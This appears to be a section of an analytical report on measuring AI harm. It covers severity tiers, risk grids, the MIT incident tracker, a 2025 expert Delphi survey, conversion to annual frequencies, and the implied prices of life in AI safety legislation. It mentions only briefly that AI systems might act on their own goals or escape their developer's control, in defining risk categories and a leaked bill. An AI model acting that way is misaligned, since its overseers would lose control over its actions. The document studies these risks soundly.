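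Multiplying by 55 at each level would have covered the same range in equal steps, with thresholds of 1, 55, 3,025, 166,375, about 9.2 million and about 503 million deaths. The top threshold is almost identical to the one in the Fibonacci version, and the middle ones are only about three to four times higher, which is a small difference when each likelihood band spans a factor of ten.

The widening steps give finer distinctions among smaller harms, which are easier to measure, but they also make frequencies harder to interpret. If events ten times as deadly were always ten times as rare, the frequency of events at or above a given level would fall by a factor of 35 from Level 2 to Level 3 but by 143 from Level 5 to Level 6. A reader who plotted frequency against level number might conclude that the worst events are unusually rare, when the steeper drop comes only from the wider spacing.

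### Combining severity and likelihood

The two ratings meet on a grid, which gives each scenario a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood band | Chance | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
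| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 in a trillion or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The data leak, at Level 2 and band 6, has a risk level of 4, but this depends on the period assessed. If the yearly chance stays at 0.3%, the chance over five years is about 1.5%, which moves the leak to band 7 and raises its risk level to 5. In the revised paper's method, assessors record the period, such as one year or five. The risk levels of two systems are comparable only if their assessors used the same period.

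The grid only partly accounts for the widths of the bands. Level 5 starts at nearly 90 times as many deaths as Level 4, so moving up from Level 4 to Level 5 should roughly offset a drop of two likelihood bands. It does in the lower rows, where Level 4 in band 3 and Level 5 in band 1 both score 4. In the higher rows, it offsets a drop of only one band. Level 4 in band 7 and Level 5 in band 6 both score 7, although the second has roughly ten times as many expected deaths.

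The grid can even give the higher score to the risk with fewer expected deaths. A 20% chance of 1,000 deaths means 200 expected deaths and gets a 7, while a 1 in 5,000 chance of 5 million deaths means 1,000 expected deaths but gets a 6. An assessor could reasonably rank risks by something other than expected deaths, but Wisakanto and colleagues want to give the most consequential pathways particular attention, and here the risk that could kill 5 million people gets the lower score.

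There is also a gap between bands 1 and 0, and aviation's limit of 1 in a billion falls into it. An assessor rating a Level 6 catastrophe with that probability would have to choose between a risk level of 6 and a risk level of 0.

### From scenarios to a report card

The report card shows the highest risk level overall and in each group of related capabilities, knowledge, tools or affected parts of society. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that milder scenarios can't lower the reported level. If another scenario in the same group has a risk level of 6, the card shows 6 for the group and omits the leak, which stays in the full log.

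Like the highest-result rule in INES, taking the maximum ignores how many risks there are. Suppose a system has ten independent Level 5 scenarios, each with a 5% chance of happening. Each scenario scores 8, so the system also scores 8. But the chance that at least one happens is about 40%, and a single Level 5 scenario with that chance would score 9.

Teams also use the highest estimate, after members have made separate estimates and compared their reasons for any wide differences. This is meant to avoid underestimating the risk, but a larger team will tend to give the same system a higher rating.

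A second output, the tallied risk matrix, is more useful for a catastrophe model because it counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood. Suppose it shows three scenarios at Level 5 or above in likelihood band 6 and two in band 5, with each likelihood covering one year. Adding up the five scenarios' lower limits, and then their upper limits, gives an exceedance frequency between 0.0032 and 0.032 a year, or a return period of roughly 31 to 310 years.

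A modeller would first have to remove duplicates. The categories overlap on purpose, so assessors may identify the same attack twice, once through the system's coding ability and again through its internet access. The list is also only a sample of possible harms, so the true frequency could be higher than the sum.

### The case for bands

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer probability bands to point estimates because new kinds of AI disaster have no failure records, so giving a figure such as 0.37% would suggest knowledge that the assessor lacks. Bands also spare assessors from working out a separate margin of error for every estimate. The researchers add that precision matters less for global catastrophes, because even a probability far below 1% can mean a large expected harm.

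The argument against false precision is convincing, but assessors who choose a band still claim to know the probability within a factor of ten. Suppose they can place each of three steps only between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The product could be from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, a range of three bands, yet they put the scenario's final likelihood in one. The report card shows only a single number, although the log records the assumptions behind that choice. Wisakanto and colleagues list error bars as a subject for future research.

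Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. People are poor at telling one very small probability from another, and estimates for rare events are hard to check. The examples supplied may limit what assessors imagine. The judgements are most subjective where a technical failure spreads through society, which is also where the largest harms arise. Different teams may not reproduce each other's results, and many organisations lack the expertise and access to the system that a thorough assessment requires. In their comparison of assessment methods, Wisakanto and colleagues rate probabilistic risk assessment "low" for enforcing objectivity.

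### An unfinished workbook

The method comes with a spreadsheet that guides assessors through each step and fills in the report card. Its first version appeared in October 2024, and an update followed in November. *The PRA for AI Workbook Tool* gives June 2025 as the expected date of the next version and lists a detailed case study of an AI model among the planned additions. In November 2025, the project's main page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, still offered the November 2024 version.

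Experts in high-risk industries reviewed the method during its development and liked how it breaks complex scenarios into steps. They also asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they start. A published case study would be a stronger test than expert review, especially if two teams assessed the same model separately and compared the levels they assigned. The revised paper still contains both apparent misprints in the severity table, which a team applying the scale to a real system would probably have noticed.

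## The MIT five-level harm scale and the 2026 expert survey

Researchers at MIT have used a simpler, five-level scale much more heavily than the six-level one. Their AI Incident Tracker rates about 1,600 reported incidents on it. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts how likely each level of harm was over the next five years. The answers are the closest thing so far to exceedance probabilities for each level of AI harm.

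### Five levels and ten kinds of harm

The kinds of harm come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, separate tangible harm, such as an injury that an outsider can verify, from intangible harm, such as discrimination, about which reasonable people may disagree. They left severity for later work. The researcher Simon Mylius published severity scales in 2024, and the MIT team adapted both sources. These are the survey's anchors for five of its ten kinds of harm:

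| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local outage | Slight irregularities | Contained breach of basic data |
| 2, minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
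| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Several countries without power | Global democratic collapse | Total surveillance state |

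The other five are property damage, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, and harm to human and civil rights. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to tell what is true) and child sexual exploitation. Neither version has a column for losing control of AI systems, although Level 5 for physical harm includes threats to humanity's existence.

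Levels 2 to 4 each cover a hundredfold range of financial losses. Level 3 covers 1 to 99 deaths, while Level 4 covers about 100 to 1 million, a ten-thousandfold range that the six-level scale divides into three levels. Someone who knew only how often Level 4 events occur could not tell whether to prepare for deaths on the scale of a plane crash or a war.

The financial anchors also have a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. Level 5 originally started at $10 billion, but six experts who tested the survey before it began thought this was too low, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion and left Level 4 as it was, because a sixth level would have made the survey harder to answer. Hurricane Sandy, at about $65 billion, and Chernobyl, at $32 billion, fall into the gap.

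Katrina, Ian and Fukushima each cost more than $100 billion, so all three would be Level 5, although none caused close to a million deaths. Level 5 is much easier to reach through financial losses than through deaths, which affects how to interpret the survey.

Mylius (2025) says in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the levels rank severity within each kind of harm, and that he does not claim they are equivalent across kinds. The table supports this, since Level 4 includes both an authoritarian takeover and a loss of $100 million. But MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, told experts in its published instructions to use the highest level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. INES has the same rule, which works only if the levels are roughly equivalent across kinds.

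### Rating incidents with a language model

The tracker takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that anyone can add to. A language model first summarises each incident and lists the harms. In a separate step it rates their severity from that list alone, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports led to wrong ratings. The data company Arcola AI now runs the process, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

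For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten kinds of harm. Their agreement score was 0.31, which statisticians call "fair", on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers then settled their differences, and several language models matched the agreed ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The models are therefore about as good as people at a task that people do not perform very consistently.

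In earlier spot checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents might be rated one or two levels away from where a human would put them. A two-level error can misstate a financial loss by a factor of 10,000.

Some of the highest financial ratings appear to be wrong. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used the tracker's data from 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were at Level 1 and 10 were at Level 5, with the other 322 at Levels 2 to 4 or without a recorded severity. It is hard to believe that ten AI incidents each directly cost $100 billion, or even $10 billion. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, apparently the UK's most expensive cyber event, cost £1.9 billion. The model may have counted temporary falls in share prices or misread some reports.

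The count at the lowest level is also hard to interpret, because the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* includes incidents with no reported harm of a given kind under "negligible". Many of the 1,166 incidents at that level may therefore have harmed nobody. The taxonomy also warns that one incident can appear under several kinds of harm, so adding the counts across categories would count it more than once.

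### Reports are not events

A catastrophe model needs the number of events per year at each tier, but the tracker counts reports. The MIT team warns that reporting is voluntary and the sample is biased. Hoffmann and Frase examined the database in 2023 and found that more than 99% of its reports were in English. They also expected it to over-represent newsworthy harms.

Serious events probably attract more reporters than minor ones, which distorts the relative frequencies of the tiers. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI causes 1,000 Level 2 events and 10 Level 4 events in a year, and that journalists report 2% of the Level 2 events and 80% of the Level 4 ones. The database would contain 20 Level 2 events and 8 Level 4 events, so Level 2 events would look 2.5 times as common as Level 4 events when they are actually 100 times as common.

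Dates are another difficulty. Atherton (2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Some were recent, but others came from editors working through older reports, and one large group came from Kosovo. A monthly rate based on this total would partly measure how hard the editors worked. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Some of that rise could reflect greater public interest in AI.

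The tracker also leaves out harm that builds up across many events, such as job losses. Its scale applies to one incident at a time.

### Scores that treat the levels as ordinal

Two papers propose ways to rank kinds of AI harm from such ratings without assuming that the levels are equally far apart. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses a different collection of incidents, the AIAAIC Repository, and ratings by human annotators. To calculate their score, AIH, the researchers sort the incidents of one kind from the lowest rating to the highest, plot the cumulative share of incidents against the rank of the rating, and measure the area under the curve. A higher score means that more incidents are near the top of the scale. Political and physical harms scored highest, and the ranking changed little when the researchers added errors to the ratings.

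Giudici and colleagues applied the same score to the MIT tracker, where ratings run from 0 (no recorded severity) to 5. With those six ratings, the area under the curve works out as

AIH = (average rating + 0.5) / 6

If every incident had a rating of 1, the score would be 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. The score for direct environmental harm is 0.2499, and nearly all of those incidents are at Level 1. AIH is therefore an average of the level numbers in another form, and it assumes equal steps between levels after all. Splitting Level 4 into two levels could change which of two harms ranks higher, even if nobody changed their mind about any incident.

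Vei and colleagues compare AIH with the Criticality Index, a cyber risk measure that averages ranks. They note that each measure is a linear transformation of the other, so a close match follows from algebra, but they also take the match as support for their score.

The 2026 paper mainly uses a different method, the relative distance-Gini, which measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels. The tracker gives each incident up to three ratings for each kind of harm: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm that the model infers from the description. Giudici and colleagues count the incidents at each level under each of these three headings, divide each count by the average for its heading, and measure the distance between every pair of levels. The index is the sum of the distances over all ordered pairs, divided by 150. It is 0 if every level has the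 same number of incidents. If all the incidents were at a single level, eight pairs would have a distance of √75 and the rest a distance of 0, so the index would be 8 × √75 / 150 = 0.462.

| Kind of harm | AIH, direct harm | Average rating this implies | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.3588 | 1.65 | 0.3592 |
| Civil rights | 0.3162 | 1.40 | 0.3701 |
| Privacy | 0.3112 | 1.37 | 0.3784 |
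| Financial | 0.3063 | 1.34 | 0.3909 |
| Differential treatment | 0.3047 | 1.33 | 0.3870 |
| Democracy | 0.2740 | 1.14 | 0.4196 |
| Physical | 0.2730 | 1.14 | 0.4377 |
| Property | 0.2595 | 1.06 | 0.4500 |
| Infrastructure | 0.2514 | 1.01 | 0.4592 |
| Environmental | 0.2499 | 1.00 | 0.4612 |

The two rankings are almost exact opposites. Environmental harm has the highest Gini because nearly every incident is at one level, "negligible". An earlier version of the tracker, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, had only one incident above Level 1 for direct environmental damage. The Gini would be the same if the negligible incidents were all catastrophic instead, because it ignores the order of the levels.

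Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, but they also suggest that their top-ranked harms may deserve closer examination when governments or companies set priorities. Anyone who followed that advice would start with the kinds of harm that the tracker has hardly recorded. A plain count of incidents at or above each level would be more informative.

### A survey of 272 experts

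The incident ratings describe reported harm, but a catastrophe model also needs to cover catastrophes that haven't happened. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts about those in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several anonymous rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's answers and reasons. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and had to have at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications. Of these, 214 completed every round.

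The survey divided AI risk into 24 types. Experts rated only the types they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each type, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five harm levels according to how likely each was over the next five years. Adding the points for a given level and all higher levels gives an exceedance probability, the chance of harm at that level or above. For example, values of 5, 15, 30, 30 and 20 for Levels 1 to 5 give a 20% chance of Level 5, a 50% chance of Level 4 or above and an 80% chance of Level 3 or above.

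Experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations continue what they are doing but add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The researchers deliberately kept that description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. These five had the highest average levels:

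| Risk | Average level | Chance of Level 5, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of Level 5, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9% to 26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9% to 18.1%) | 5% to 10% |

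"Dangerous capabilities" means AI systems with abilities that could cause mass harm, whether through misuse, accident or the systems' own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of experts, not how wrong the experts might be.

Mitigations lowered the average level of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53, but every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Three of the risks in the table stayed above 10%, as did environmental harm (12%) and inequality (11%).

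The figure for environmental harm contrasts sharply with the tracker, which has almost no environmental incidents rated above "negligible". The survey question was about harm from data centres' energy use and from making AI hardware, which no single incident report would capture.

### What the average level hides

Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics both average 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe (Level 5) are 21.5% and 16.6%. The average level equals 1 plus the exceedance probabilities for Levels 2 to 5, so those four probabilities add up to 2.49 for both risks. Levels 2 to 4 account for 2.275 of that total for dangerous capabilities and 2.324 for competitive dynamics. Competitive dynamics therefore has a higher exceedance probability for at least one of those three levels, which offsets its lower chance of catastrophe.

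Averaging the levels gives every one-level increase the same weight. Moving one percentage point from Level 1 to Level 2 raises the average by 0.01, as does moving one from Level 4 to Level 5, even though the first change might mean more broken bones and the second might mean millions of deaths.

The tie also depends on how the levels are numbered, as any average of tiers does. If the top level were numbered 6 instead of 5, dangerous capabilities would average 3.71 and competitive dynamics 3.66. The chances of catastrophe are a better basis for ranking the two risks, but that ranking is still uncertain because the intervals overlap and a different group of experts rated each risk.

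### From five years to an annual frequency

To use the 21.5% in a catastrophe model, a modeller has to turn it into a yearly frequency, λ. If catastrophes arrive independently at a constant rate, then 1 − e^(−5λ) = 0.215, which gives

λ = −ln(0.785) / 5 = 0.048 per year

The return period is about 21 years. The same calculation gives these return periods for all five risks:

| Risk | Business as usual (years) | Pragmatic mitigations (years) |
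|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21 | 39 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21 | 39 |
| Power centralisation | 25 | 43 |
| Competitive dynamics | 28 | 69 |
| False information | 37 | 47 to 97 |

If the rate doubled every year instead of staying constant, it would have to start at 0.008 a year and end at 0.125 a year to reach the same 21.5% over five years. The return period would fall from about 130 years to eight, so the constant-rate figure of 21 years would not fit either the start or the end of the period.

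The 21.5% is also an average over experts who disagreed most about this number. Saeri and colleagues report that typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, while experts diverged sharply on the chance of catastrophe. If half of them had said 0% and the other half 43%, the average would still be 21.5%. Converting each group's answer to a frequency before averaging would give 0.056 a year instead of 0.048. The difference is small, but a single figure would hide the fact that half the experts expected no catastrophe, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves would show it.

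A more basic problem is that the experts may not have been thinking of single events. The question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk over five years, with no instruction on whether to rate the worst event or add up all the harm. One expert wrote that losses from AI bias would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, even with mitigations. Over five years, losses at that rate would total $100 billion, the threshold for Level 5. If AI added 4% to the roughly $500 billion that cybercrime is thought to cost the world each year, the extra damage would also reach Level 5 in five years, even without a large attack.

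An insurer would recognise this as the difference between the worst-event curve and the annual-total curve. If the experts were estimating totals, a return period of 21 years is meaningless because it doesn't refer to any single event. The problem is probably worst for inequality, environmental harm and false information, and smaller for weapons and cyberattacks.

A modeller also cannot add up the 24 risks to get a total frequency for Level 5, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and a race between developers might be the reason the system was available. If the 18 risks above 10% were independent, the chance that at least one led to catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. If every catastrophe also counted as a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, the total would be only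 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer one.

### Attaching money to the top level

At the lower financial anchor for Level 5, the average annual loss is 0.048 × $100 billion, or $4.8 billion. At $10 trillion, it is $480 billion. The smaller loss is about 1% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, and the larger is nearly equal to that cost.

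The width of Level 5 matters far more here than the experts' uncertainty about probability. Moving from the bottom of the 95% interval (16.9%) to the top (26.4%) raises the frequency by a factor of about 1.7. The loss is a hundred times larger at the upper financial anchor than at the lower one, and the upper anchor of $10 trillion is not a maximum. A more precise survey of probabilities would barely narrow the range unless it also divided Level 5.

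The calculation also assumes that every catastrophe costs at least $100 billion. But a risk can instead reach Level 5 through deaths, a global democratic collapse or a total surveillance state, and the survey doesn't record which an expert had in mind. Saeri and colleagues suspect that some experts focused on the harm that was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. If so, the 21.5% would mostly be a forecast of expensive damage, while newspaper readers who see "catastrophic" would probably think of a million deaths.

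Saeri and colleagues say that the anchors within a level may not be equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. The implied exchange rate between deaths and dollars also changes from level to level. They describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies" and add that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across the 10% line. They recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on a severity scale.

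They are less cautious when they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks, including those for dams. That comparison holds only if the catastrophes are similar in size. A dam regulator knows roughly how many people live downstream, whereas Level 5 covers everything from another Hurricane Katrina to human extinction.

### Much lower figures from forecasting tournaments

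Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates for AI. Saeri and colleagues cite a range of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, and their own figure for dangerous capabilities is 60 to 2,000 times higher.

Much of the gap could come from the definition of a catastrophe, since the tournament threshold was 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. The expected number of Level 5 events from dangerous capabilities over five years is 0.24. If events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, dividing by 800 gives 0.0003, or 0.03%, which is inside the tournament range. If frequency is instead inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll, the result is about 0.9%, which is above that range. Nobody knows which rule, if any, AI catastrophes would follow, so the two sets of figures might be compatible.

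The choice of experts probably affected the ratings too. They specialise in AI risk and rated the risks closest to their own work. Some had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. They also had no track record of accurate predictions. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists anyway because they thought a generalist could hardly tell 24 technical risks apart.

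They also compare their results with a public forecasting question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses, and say the two agree to within a factor of ten. The question's death threshold is a thousand times lower than theirs, though its financial threshold is much closer. A cleaner test would ask both specialists and forecasters for the chances of a single event killing at least 1,000, 1 million and 800 million people. Each person would then supply three points on an exceedance curve, which would separate disagreements about probability from disagreements about what counts as a catastrophe.

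## What tier frequencies can and cannot replace

The frequencies from a catastrophe model built on severity tiers are sometimes enough to choose between two AI systems or two safety policies. In other cases the choice depends on how much worse each tier is than the one below it, and someone has to quantify that difference.

### Expected harm from tier frequencies

Suppose a regulator gives each of five tiers a value for how bad a typical event in it is. The values can be dollars, deaths or points on an invented scale, provided that they rise from each tier to the next. If F₁ to F₅ are the exceedance frequencies and v₁ to v₅ are the values, the expected harm per year is

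H = F₁v₁ + F₂(v₂ − v₁) + F₃(v₃ − v₂) + F₄(v₄ − v₃) + F₅(v₅ − v₄)

Each term in H is an exceedance frequency times the increase in value from the tier below. An event in tier 3 counts towards F₁, F₂ and F₃, so it adds v₁ + (v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂), which equals v₃. If the values were in dollars and there were thousands of very narrow tiers, H would be an insurer's average annual loss.

The frequencies come from the model. The steps in value are a judgement about harm, which the model can't supply.

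### Choices that need no values

One option dominates another if its exceedance frequency is no higher at any tier and lower for at least one. Suppose a safeguard doesn't affect minor incidents but halves the exceedance frequencies of tiers 3, 4 and 5. To calculate the reduction in expected harm, multiply the reduction in each tier's exceedance frequency by the difference in harm between that tier and the one below, then add the three results. Each difference is positive, so the safeguard reduces expected harm whether a tier 5 event is twice as bad as a tier 4 event or a million times as bad.

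People who disagree about the price of a life can therefore agree that the safeguard reduces harm. Economists use the same test, called first-order stochastic dominance, to compare gambles without knowing how much each person values an extra dollar.

Dominance can hold even when the estimated frequencies are badly wrong. If a modeller overestimates the number of attackers tenfold, the frequencies with and without the safeguard may both be ten times too high, and the safeguard still dominates. This helps with AI because a safeguard's effect is probably easier to estimate than the absolute frequency of a catastrophe.

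The dominance test assumes that the same tier values apply to both options. A safeguard that halved the number of tier 4 events while making each one five times as deadly, without pushing any into tier 5, would pass the test but cause more deaths. The test also leaves out what a safeguard costs, so it can't show that one is worth having.

### When the curves cross

Many choices involve a trade between small and large disasters. Suppose a government has to decide how hospitals, banks and power companies should use AI. Under option A they all use one well-tested model, which rarely fails but can fail everywhere at once. Under option B they use several different models that are less reliable. With invented frequencies, the calculation looks like this:

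| Tier | Exceedance frequency, A | Exceedance frequency, B | Harm with tenfold values, A | Harm with tenfold values, B | Harm with hundredfold values, A | Harm with hundredfold values, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 99 | 148.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 9 | 10.8 | 990 | 1,188 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 9 | 7.2 | 9,900 | 7,920 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 9 | 3.6 | 99,000 | 39,600 |
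| Total | | | 44 | 47.1 | 109,997 | 48,868.5 |

"Tenfold" means that tier values rise from 1 to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so the steps are 1, 9, 90, 900 and 9,000. With those values, option A is slightly better, at 44 against 47.1. If each tier is instead a hundred times as bad as the one below, option B is much better with the same frequencies, at about 48,900 against 110,000.

The preference switches when each tier is about 11.3 times as bad as the one below. Raising only the value of tier 5, from 10,000 to about 15,200, also makes the two options equal. Errors in the frequencies also move the switching point. If option B's tier 5 frequency were 0.0008 instead of 0.0004, a small error for an event that rare, the switching point would be about 14.8.

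Any two curves that cross can produce this disagreement. A large enough increase in harm from tier 4 to tier 5 favours option B, and values that put nearly all the harm in tier 1 favour option A. Near the top of the scale, the disagreement is partly moral. Some people think human extinction would be about ten times as bad as the death of a tenth of humanity, because ten times as many people would die. Others think it would be far worse, because there would be no later generations.

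The frequencies still narrow the question, because the government only needs to judge whether the steps between tiers are larger than about 11, not put an exact price on each tier.

### What survives without a loss axis

| Output | Available from tier frequencies alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency limit for each tier | Yes | It only requires counting events at or above the tier |
| Distribution of a year's worst event | Yes | It only requires ranking events |
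| Dominance | Yes | It holds for every increasing set of values |
| Distribution of a year's total harm | No | Tiers can't be added |
| Average annual loss | No | It requires a value for each tier |
| Insurance premiums | No | They depend on expected losses in money |
| Capital | No | It depends on the size of a loss in money |
| Cost-benefit test | No | Costs and benefits need a common unit |
| Differences within a tier | No | All events in a tier count the same |
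| Size of events in an open top tier | No | The tier has no upper limit |

Aviation and nuclear regulators already use frequency limits for each severity class. The chance that a year's worst event reaches tier 2 or above is 1 − e^(−frequency), which is 63% under option A and 78% under option B. The median worst event is in tier 2 under both options.

Most of the lost outputs require adding losses together. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues write the total loss over a period as

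X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the random number of events and each Z is the loss from one event. If the Zs are tiers, the sum has no meaning.

Insurers therefore can't set premiums from tier frequencies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents partly because all pricing requires data on the frequency and severity of losses. Insurers face the same problem when deciding how much capital to hold against bad years. Under option A, an event in tier 4 or above happens once in 100 years on average. If tier 4 covers losses from $1 billion to $10 billion, the insurer knows which tier to prepare for but could be wrong about the amount by a factor of ten.

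Governments may also want a cost-benefit test. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would add $5 billion a year to the economy and has a tier 5 frequency of 0.001 a year. Counting only that tier, the benefits outweigh the risk if an average tier 5 event does less than $5 trillion of harm. To apply the test, an assessor would need an estimate of that harm as well as the frequency.

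Tier frequencies can also hide improvements. Suppose tier 4 covers events that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people, and better emergency planning would cut the death toll of a typical event from 9,000 to 1,100. The frequency of tier 4 events would stay the same, although the planning would save 7,900 lives in a typical event.

### Small events that never add up

If each tier is ten times as harmful as the one below, 1,000 tier 2 events do as much harm as one tier 5 event. Adding 1,000 tier 2 events a year to option A would raise the exceedance frequencies of tiers 1 and 2 by 1,000 and leave those of tiers 3 to 5 unchanged. A government that looked only at the top tiers would miss added harm equal to one tier 5 event a year.

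*California SB 53* (2025) has the same limitation. It applies its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage to "a single incident", so forty incidents that each killed 30 people would not cross it, despite causing 1,200 deaths in total.

Part of this problem is easy to fix. A model that records deaths and dollar losses separately can add up each over a year, so it can report how often annual deaths exceed 1,000 without putting a price on a life. Grouping incidents with a common cause, as the Cyber Monitoring Centre did with the attacks on M&S and the Co-op, would fix some of the rest. Damage to courts or elections has no unit, so it still could not be added up into a yearly total.

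### Prices hidden in the anchors

A tier with thresholds for several kinds of harm implies an exchange rate between them, even if nobody meant to set one. Level 5 on the MIT scale starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An event that just reaches either threshold gets the same rating, so one death counts the same as $100,000 in losses.

The threshold in California's law implies a much higher price of $20 million for each death or serious injury ($1 billion divided by 50 people). The New York State Senate's amendment to the RAISE Act uses the same numbers, and so does the FRONTIER Act, which also excludes falls in share value from property damage. These definitions cover any "foreseeable and material" risk above the threshold, and none gives a frequency.

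The AI developer Anthropic (2026) recommended California's definition in a policy framework in June. Its draft federal bill leaked in October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk that exceeds the same thresholds and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about overriding state laws.

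An earlier version of SB 53, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50 and kept the $1 billion. Changing that one number doubled the implied price:

| Threshold | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT scale, Level 5 | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| MIT scale, Level 4 | 100 deaths | $100 million | $1 million |
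| Six-level scale, Level 2 | 20 deaths | $200 million | $10 million |
| SB 53, earlier version | 100 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft | 50 deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |

US officials have an explicit figure to compare these with, the value of a statistical life, which is the amount analysts use for the benefit of preventing one expected death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for 2025. At that value, 50 deaths equate to $710 million, fairly close to $1 billion, though the gap is wider for serious injuries. A loss of $100 billion equates to about 7,000 deaths, so the two anchors for Level 5 on the MIT scale differ by a factor of about 140.

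The lawmakers and the MIT team may have meant the either-or threshold only as a practical way to decide which events deserve attention, not as an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. But a model that reports one frequency for the tier applies that rate anyway. Suppose one safeguard prevents an event that would kill a million people and another prevents an equally likely loss of $100 billion. Both reduce the Level 5 frequency by the same amount, so a regulator who saw only that frequency would have no reason to prefer the first.

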